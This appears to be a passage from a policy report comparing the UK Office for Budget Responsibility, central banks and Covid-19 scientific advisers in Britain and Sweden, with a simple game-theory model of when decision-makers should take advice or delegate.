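Ministers still decide on taxes and spending, and set the fiscal rules, which limit government borrowing and debt. The OBR forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet those rules. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes two of the OBR's legal protections. Under a 2011 Act, it has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and ministers cannot appoint or dismiss the three people who run its forecasts without the consent of a committee of MPs. Britain's AI Security Institute has neither protection.

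The OBR is not allowed to recommend policies. Sir Robert Chote, its first chair, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that 42 of the world's 55 or so fiscal councils make recommendations. He was wary of claims that the OBR had forced a Chancellor to do something, because a Chancellor may lawfully reject its forecast, change the rules or accept missing them.

A forecast can nearly determine a decision. In October 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, left herself a margin of only £9.9 billion against her main rule, measured several years ahead. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its estimate of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, which took about £16 billion off its forecast of tax revenue, more than her whole earlier margin. She had chosen both the rule and the margin, so Chote's point still holds, but it is uncomfortable for an assessor when billions of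 pounds in taxes depend on a number that experts can reasonably put a little higher or lower. Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026) reported in September that MPs wanted politicians to stop blaming the forecaster for hard decisions.

#### How well the OBR has forecast

Richard Hughes, Chote's successor, gave the same hearing a mixed account of the OBR's accuracy. Its forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's had been for the first three years ahead, but less accurate for the fourth and fifth. Hughes blamed the errors in the later years partly on the OBR's persistent optimism about productivity and partly on bigger shocks than the Treasury had faced. In 2023 the OBR acknowledged that it tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing, the same direction of error that Osborne had complained about. Independence removed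 the motive for flattering forecasts, but it did not stop forecasters from being too optimistic.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines its March 2024 forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the following financial year. The government borrowed £152 billion. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and a new government raised spending that autumn. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, even if few people believe the government will stick to it. In the past few years the OBR has gained the right to replace departments' spending plans with its own estimate of what their services will cost.

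The law requires the OBR to publish an evaluation of its past forecasts at least once a year. None of the AI bodies has a similar duty to compare its past assessments with what happened.

Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, argue that the arrangement saves money. They cite studies which found that countries with good fiscal rules and an independent watchdog pay 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points less to borrow, and estimate that this would save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year. This probably overstates the OBR's own contribution, because careful governments may be more likely to set up watchdogs, and a change in interest rates affects existing debt only as the government replaces it.

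They also cite the "mini-budget" of September 2022, when ministers announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from about 3.8% to about 5% in three trading days. Investors disliked the borrowing as well as the missing forecast, so it is unclear from this episode how much a forecast alone would have helped.

#### The early release

On 26 November 2025 the OBR accidentally released its forecast, which included all the main Budget measures, before Reeves had announced them. The file was already on its website, at an address that followed the pattern of earlier reports. People made 44 failed attempts to open it that morning before one succeeded, and it stayed available for 33 minutes, according to the OBR's account reported by the BBC (2025). Reuters was publishing details at 11:41, according to City AM's *Budget documents accessed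 thousands of times before release*.

PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* reported that the investigators called the leak the OBR's worst failure in 15 years. Hughes resigned on 1 December. The National Cyber Security Centre later attributed the leak to a faulty website set-up, not an attack, and found that people had also opened the previous March's forecast 16 times before its publication.

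The mistake made the OBR more dependent on the ministry it checks, although it had nothing to do with the quality of the forecast. On the cyber centre's advice, the Treasury began publishing the OBR's market-sensitive documents on the government's website. The committee's chair stressed that the Treasury would not interfere with them. In June 2026 the OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) described the arrangement as interim. Meanwhile the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a new chair, and two people did the work of three until MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July.

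Curtice and colleagues attribute some of this to a lack of money. The OBR has to negotiate its budget with the Treasury, and it has half the staff of the Belgian body with similar forecasting duties and a third of the staff of the Dutch one. The OBR also relies on analysts in government departments for much of its detail. An office can have strong legal protection for its findings and still depend on the government for its budget, its website and the appointment of its leaders.

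A quieter dispute in the same weeks was about what Reeves knew on 4 November, when she gave a speech that prepared voters for tax rises and mentioned weak productivity. After the Budget, Hughes wrote to MPs that the OBR had told the Treasury on 31 October that, before any new measures, Reeves was on course to meet her main rule with £4.2 billion to spare. Opponents accused her of misleading the public, while her defenders said that such a thin margin justified raising taxes. Voters could have this argument only because the OBR, as the assessor, published the figures and the dates.

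Curtice and colleagues want the OBR to publish its forecast before ministers add their new policies. The Dutch forecaster publishes a draft in August, a month before the budget, so ministers and the public work from the same numbers. Early publication could leave markets guessing for weeks about the government's response.

### When a decision-maker can believe an adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sets out a simple economic model of the choice between taking advice and handing over the decision. In the model, one person knows the facts, another decides, and they want slightly different things.

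Suppose the right level of restriction on a product lies somewhere between 0 (none) and 1 (a ban), and every value is equally likely. The assessor knows the right level. The decision-maker wants to set exactly that level, but the assessor is more cautious and wants a level 0.1 higher.

The assessor cannot credibly report the exact number. If the true number is 0.5 but the assessor wants the decision-maker to act as if it were 0.6, the assessor has a reason to report 0.6. The decision-maker knows this and subtracts 0.1, so the assessor reports 0.7, and the adjustments continue until the reported number is uninformative.

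The assessor can still be honest if the report is less precise. Suppose the assessor can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the decision-maker responds by choosing the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the assessor wants the decision-maker to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the assessor has no reason to lie. If the truth is 0.25, the assessor wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and honestly says "below". If the truth is 0.35, the assessor wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and honestly says "above".

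Three categories would not work. For the assessor to report honestly at each boundary, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap, or 0.4. Three such ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, but only 1 is available.

The usual measure of the decision-maker's loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the choice and the truth. For a range of length L, it is L² ÷ 12. With the two categories:

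0.3 × (0.3² ÷ 12) + 0.7 × (0.7² ÷ 12) = about 0.031

If the decision-maker lets the assessor decide, the choice is always 0.1 too high, and the mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.010. The decision-maker does better by delegating, because a small, predictable bias adds less error than the lost detail. Wouter Dessein reached this conclusion in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

Handing the decision to the adviser is no longer better when the adviser and the decision-maker disagree more. With a gap of 0.3, the adviser cannot credibly report even two categories, so the decision-maker learns nothing and picks 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.083. Handing over the decision gives an error of 0.3² = 0.090, which is slightly worse.

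The decision-maker can also let the assessor choose any level up to a cap, a middle course that Bengt Holmström studied in his work on delegation. In this example, the best cap is 1 minus the gap.

| Gap between the two | Decision-maker decides after advice | Assessor decides freely | Assessor decides below the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
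| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Limited authority does better than both alternatives in every row of the table. Central banking resembles the last column. In Britain, the Chancellor sets the 2% inflation target, the Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate, and the governor must write an open letter if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target.

Jeremy Stein, who later served as a Fed governor, applied the same logic to announcements in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989). In his model, the Fed would like to shift the market's expectations about the exchange rate, so it has a reason to misstate its plans, and traders know it. They therefore won't believe a precise announcement, but they can believe a broad range. On this view, central bankers are sometimes vague because traders would not believe a more precise statement, even an honest one.

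The numbers depend on strong assumptions:

- Every true value is equally likely, and the harm from a mistake grows with its square.
- Both sides know the size of the gap, and it never changes.
- The assessor knows the truth exactly and the decision-maker knows nothing.
- Talk costs the assessor nothing, and nobody can check it.
- The two deal with each other only once, and the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to a response.

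Real institutions can change the last two. If outsiders can inspect the data or repeat the test, an assessor who exaggerates risks being caught. If the assessor makes forecasts every few months and publishes its errors, a habit of exaggerating will show. The OBR does both to some degree, and it has no obvious reason to want higher taxes than the Chancellor does, so its advice can be precise and Britain has less need to give it control of the budget.

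The model also assumes that the gap stays the same after the government delegates the decision. An assessor who gains the power to ban products will attract lobbyists, and may move closer to the industry's view or come to enjoy the power. A government that delegates a decision because its experts seem nearly unbiased could later find that they have become more biased.

### What central banks rely on

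Central banks have had several advantages that help people trust them with all three tasks:

- **A narrow mandate.** The Bank of England's main job is stable prices, and it supports the government's other economic aims only where that job allows.
- **A measurable target.** Inflation is either near 2% or it isn't, and a separate statistics office measures it.
- **Frequent feedback.** New inflation figures arrive every month, and the MPC votes eight times a year, so it can correct a mistake within weeks.
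- **Published reasons.** Minutes, votes and forecasts let outsiders compare a decision with the evidence behind it.
- **Legal independence.** Ministers cannot overrule an interest rate decision in normal times. When the British government announced in May 1997 that it would give the Bank this freedom, investors' expectations of long-run inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point.

The mandate is narrow but still leaves a value judgement to officials. When an energy shock raises prices and slows growth at once, bringing inflation down quickly causes more job losses than bringing it down slowly, and a 2% target does not set the pace. The OBR noted in June 2026 that fighting in the Middle East had sharply raised energy prices again.

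The legal protection has come under strain in the United States. President Trump demanded lower interest rates from the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, for much of 2025. In August he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause", and the Supreme Court left Cook in office while it considered the case. In September Stephen Miran joined the Fed's board while on unpaid leave from his job as Trump's chief economic adviser. At his first meeting he cast the only vote for a larger rate cut.

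In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. He said the real reason was that the Fed set interest rates based on its own assessment instead of "following the preferences of the President". Trump then chose Kevin Warsh, who had reviewed the Bank of England's openness in 2014, to succeed Powell.

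Official statistics have come under pressure too. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official figures on American jobs and inflation, hours after it published weak employment numbers. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. In Britain, so few people were answering the official employment survey by 2023 that the statistics office had to suspend some of its results, and the MPC has since had to set interest rates with poorer information about the labour market.

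## Scientific advice on Covid-19 in Britain and Sweden

In March 2020 governments had days to decide whether to close schools and shops. They had little data and no agreed measure of success, since a policy that slowed the virus could also put people out of work, disrupt their schooling and restrict their freedom. In Britain a group of scientists assessed the risk and ministers decided what to do. In Sweden one expert agency assessed the risk, largely set the response and explained it to the public, and ministers mostly went along with it.

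Both countries later held official inquiries. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. Sweden's Corona Commission, which the government appointed in 2020, finished its work in February 2022.

### How questions reached the scientists

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a temporary panel that the government convenes in a crisis. It advises but does not make policy. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired SAGE and took its advice to ministers in person. Its written advice took the form of minutes.

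Departments were supposed to send questions through the Cabinet Office, but they often went straight to SAGE's sub-groups. Some questions were too vague to answer, while others were too detailed for the evidence, so the modellers had to simulate one specific policy after another. Catherine Noakes, who chaired a sub-group, recalled "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought senior scientists and officials should have sorted the requests centrally from the start.

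The government also failed to tell the scientists what it was trying to achieve. Stopping the virus and keeping the number of patients within hospital capacity call for different measures. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Southwood's group had made a similar guess about offal in 1989. When scientists guess what ministers will tolerate, they make part of the decision for them, and ministers may never learn that an option is missing.

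Vallance and Whitty had a good reason for not reporting ministers' discussions back to SAGE, as they wanted to keep politics from influencing the advice. But this made it harder for the scientists to guess which policies were realistic. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, also said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE had affected. The Red Book had warned that separation could cause such problems. They eased after December 2020, when the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce began attending SAGE and the modellers' meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were realistic.

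SAGE's minutes gave a single central view. After the 2009 flu pandemic, a reviewer had recommended that ministers receive one rounded statement of the science. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, objected that this hid minority views and steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, replied that a Prime Minister who received several opinions would ask which scientist to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett largely sided with Van-Tam, but wanted the minutes to state how confident the group was and why it was uncertain.

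Britain had no economic equivalent of SAGE. SAGE's remit left out economic costs, and the Treasury produced no estimate of what a lockdown, or the lack of one, would cost overall. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said such an estimate was not possible. Nobody knew how the virus itself would affect the economy or how people would behave. Many would have avoided restaurants without any law, so the cost of the lockdown itself was hard to isolate. These are fair objections to a precise figure, but epidemic modellers also faced uncertainty about behaviour and still produced scenarios. In June 2020 officials discussed setting up an economic version of SAGE, but they dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett called that confidence misplaced.

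### March 2020

In early March the British government planned to slow the epidemic with limited measures. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than scientists had estimated and that hospitals could be overwhelmed under the plan, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and households to quarantine if a member fell ill. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had brought in restrictions sooner.

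A week matters a great deal when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If new infections double every three and a half days, they rise from 50,000 a day to 200,000 a day in a week. Ministers had trouble understanding this. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

The scientists were partly responsible for the delay. The BBC reported that Vallance told the Inquiry they had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. Even if ministers had followed the early March advice exactly, they would have acted too late.

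The Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of the total. The figure comes from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. In a 2021 paper, they estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. It could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

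The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the figure. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter to the Inquiry, objected that this overstated the certainty. It also pointed out that the modelled scenario had both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier, so an earlier lockdown alone would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives.

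Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definitive. The main report had said "estimated" and "could have". He added that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood. That is reasonable, since the case for acting earlier does not depend on one model. But the Inquiry, which was itself examining how governments use science, had lost a caveat between the full report and the summary that most people read, as ministers did with Southwood's warning about BSE.

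### September 2020

Cases were rising again in September. The government first responded with the "rule of six", a limit on the size of social gatherings, which SAGE had warned was unlikely to be effective. On 20 September Johnson heard from several scientists with opposing views, including critics of lockdowns and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told* reports that Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, called that month the "worst moment of the pandemic" in her evidence. She did not remember Johnson saying anything in response to the scientists' advice.

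On 21 September SAGE recommended a list of measures, including working from home and a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to push infections down. The next day the government told people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m., but it did not order a circuit breaker. Infections kept rising, and England entered a four-week lockdown on 5 November. In the Inquiry's executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, Hallett found that Johnson should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October. Hallett also found that it could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, and "might conceivably" have avoided it.

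Wales's experience supports the caution in that last claim. It had a 17-day lockdown of this kind from 23 October, and cases fell but began rising again within weeks. A circuit breaker gives the government time, and its value depends on how the government uses that time.

SAGE's role is advisory, so Johnson was entitled to reject its recommendation, but he had only half of the information he needed. A Treasury briefing for that month's ministerial meeting called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" for the economy and advised the Chancellor to "push back strongly". It did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one.

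Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit breaker costs £10 billion, and that without it there is a 60% chance of a later lockdown costing £20 billion. Waiting then costs £12 billion on average, not counting deaths. If the circuit breaker would certainly prevent the later lockdown, it pays for itself. If it only halves the chance, it costs £10 billion and saves an average of £6 billion, so the case for it rests on the lives it would save. The word "catastrophic" does not help a minister tell these situations apart. In October Johnson wrote on a strategy paper, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

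The public learned what SAGE had recommended when the government published the minutes on 12 October. The next day Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker. Publication did not change the decision, but voters could now see that ministers had made it against the scientists' advice.

When Johnson announced the November lockdown, he justified it partly with draft worst-case scenarios. These showed what could happen under certain assumptions, not what the modellers expected. Newspapers and politicians treated them as forecasts and attacked the modellers when the scenarios did not come true.

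### Sweden's expert agency

Tegnell worked for the Public Health Agency, and his regular press briefings made him the public face of Sweden's response. The agency's director-general, Johan Carlson, had the final say within it. Swedish agencies have a good deal of autonomy, and the constitution bars ministers from telling them how to decide individual cases. The agency is responsible for public health in the widest sense, so before it proposed closing a school it weighed the infections prevented against the harm to pupils. By the time a proposal reached the Swedish government, the agency had already done much of the balancing that British ministers did themselves.

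The Corona Commission (2022) criticised this arrangement in its final report, finding that the government had "too one-sided a dependence" on the agency's assessments and that responsibility for them ultimately rested on one person. Ministers had accepted the assessments largely uncritically until late autumn 2020. The commission acknowledged that a government cannot settle scientific disputes, but thought ministers should have heard other scientists, if only to learn how uncertain the agency's view was. The agency appointed an outside reference group only on 17 April 2020, after it had settled its approach.

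The commission thought the approach of relying more on voluntary advice than on legal orders was fundamentally correct, and it supported keeping schools for younger children open. But it found the measures too few and too late. It said Sweden should have told people returning from skiing holidays in late February to stay at home for a week, and should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor meeting places in mid-March. Sweden did not limit public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March.

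One reason for the delay was the standard of proof. Swedish law requires measures against infection to rest on science and proven experience, and the agency asked for evidence before acting, even though nobody had proven experience of a new virus. The commission preferred the practice of fire brigades, which send enough engines for a large fire and call some back if the fire is small.

Sweden handled economic policy differently. In the same month, and with the same lack of data, ministers took charge and set aside more than 300 billion kronor for special measures during 2020, though they used only half of it. The commission praised them for putting speed ahead of precision. The difference may not be due entirely to who was in charge, since politicians find it easier to hand out money than to close restaurants. But the economic response shows that the government could act quickly without waiting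 for proof.

Ministers began to lead on infection control late in 2020. In July they had been content with three scenarios from the agency for the whole year ahead. They did not ask for regular analyses until late November, although on 8 October they had received information suggesting a worse situation than the agency's worst case. That autumn they restricted alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without a request from the agency. The Local reported that documents the commission obtained show the Prime Minister, Stefan Löfven, trying to take more control from the end of October. The health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected the criticism that the government had depended too heavily on one agency.

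The Swedish Public Health Agency's advice to the public was often vague. It told restaurant guests to keep "a sensible distance" and asked people to think about whether an Easter trip was necessary, when it could have said "two metres" and "stay at home". The government's published strategy also listed allaying concern among its aims. Sweden's Corona Commission said this could suggest that the authorities might withhold worrying information. Italian officials before the L'Aquila earthquake and British officials during the BSE crisis had run into the same difficulty when they tried to reassure the public.

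### Comparing the deaths

More than 15,000 people in Sweden had died of Covid-19 by early 2022. In spring 2020, Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe, but the commission found that its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, was among the lowest.

Sweden's result depends on the comparison. About 98,100 people died there in 2020, about 7,100 (8%) more than the 2015 to 2019 average of about 91,000 a year. Deaths were unusually low in 2019, at 88,800, and measured against that year alone the excess is 9,300, or 10%. The choice of comparison country matters even more. By the end of 2020, Sweden had recorded roughly ten times as many Covid-19 deaths per head as Norway, which closed its schools and borders in March, but over the two years Sweden did better than many countries with long lockdowns.

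These figures do not isolate the effect of the advisory system, because countries also differ in household size, health and how early the virus arrived. The Corona Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) noted that mobile phone data showed Swedes moving around less in March 2020 before the agency asked them to work from home. Many deaths were in homes for older people, where carers had long worked under poor conditions. The commission's case against relying on one agency is based mainly on the delay in spring 2020, and a low two-year total does not rebut it.

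### The dispute over "following the science"

British ministers or their advisers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty and Vallance often stood beside the minister, but no economist was there to explain the other side of the decision. McLean thought this encouraged the belief that science alone was driving policy.

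Rishi Sunak, Chancellor during the pandemic, told *The Spectator* in August 2022 that the government should not have empowered the scientists as it did, and complained that nobody had properly discussed the costs of lockdown. Lord Weir, Northern Ireland's education minister in 2020, told the Inquiry that scientific advice was often the main basis for decisions there, though it did not dictate them.

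Others said the phrase gave ministers cover. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called it a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Edmunds made the same accusation, according to *Core government decision making and political governance*, an article by a bereaved families' group. Vallance thought ministers sometimes wanted to "hide behind" the science, and that the phrase had "elided the advice with the policy". In a closing statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), defenders of SAGE called the phrase unhelpful because it obscured the difference between advising and deciding.

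Johnson said he had realised by 28 February 2020 that only elected politicians could settle the moral dilemmas, but the slogan stayed in use for weeks afterwards. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that the slogan put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. After the report came out, the former minister Michael Gove warned against "oversimplifying" its conclusions and Nadine Dorries called it "sensationalist", according to The Independent.

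In Britain, the record better supports the second group of critics. Ministers could set the advice aside, as they did in September. The Inquiry's hearings also showed that they had launched Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020, without consulting their scientific advisers. Sunak's complaint has more force for the spring, when ministers had detailed epidemic models and no comparable economic analysis. But the remedy was better economic analysis, which was the Treasury's job. The claim that experts had too much power fits Sweden better, because the government there largely let the agency choose.

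Scientists in Britain faced abuse and threats. Two men accosted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Hallett thought the slogan might have contributed to such abuse by implying that scientists had dictated the rules.

Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, put it better on 23 April 2020, when she told the public that the science would never be exact and that her government would also have to make careful judgements. Hallett suggests the phrase "informed by the science", but admits that it still leaves out the other things ministers weigh.

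### What each country changed

In the first weeks of the pandemic, the British government said it was following advice that it refused to publish, much as officials had cited secret advice during the BSE crisis. SAGE had previously released its minutes only after an emergency ended. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which advised in public. Vallance pressed for publication, and the Cabinet Office released all the minutes on 29 May 2020. By April 2021 the government had published 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. It never did the same for its economic advice, so outsiders could not check that.

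Hallett left the basic division of labour alone. She recommended that:

- governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible in an emergency, with exceptions such as national security
- a central taskforce collect the questions for advisers and combine the answers
- one group of ministers set the strategy and another carry it out
- Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, who both advised the health department and managed part of it, become an independent adviser

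She also called on the Treasury to prepare proper economic models for a future pandemic, including the cost of doing nothing.

The Corona Commission proposed that the Public Health Agency should no longer be the only source of advice on a pandemic, and that ministers should take clear responsibility for the response and for speaking to the public. It also proposed a new central body that could give agencies binding orders in a crisis when there is no time to wait for the government, and wanted officials to have a duty to act early, even when the evidence was uncertain. In late 2022 a new Swedish government moved crisis co-ordination from the justice ministry to the Prime Minister's Office, which the commission had favoured. The move strengthens the centre of government but does not by itself give ministers a second source of scientific advice.

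The UK Government (2026) broadly accepted Hallett's recommendations in March. Its crisis handbook now proposes separate strategy and operations committees, and the government has drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce. It passed her other findings, including the one on economic modelling, to policy teams without making any specific commitment.

The government promised less on publication than it had been asked for. SAGE's guidance now says that minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and ministers in office at the time would decide whether to withhold technical advice. The government listed public opinion among the factors they could weigh, so a minister could cite public anger as a reason to keep the advice secret. The Food Standards Agency does not depend on ministers in this way, because it has the legal power to publish its advice.
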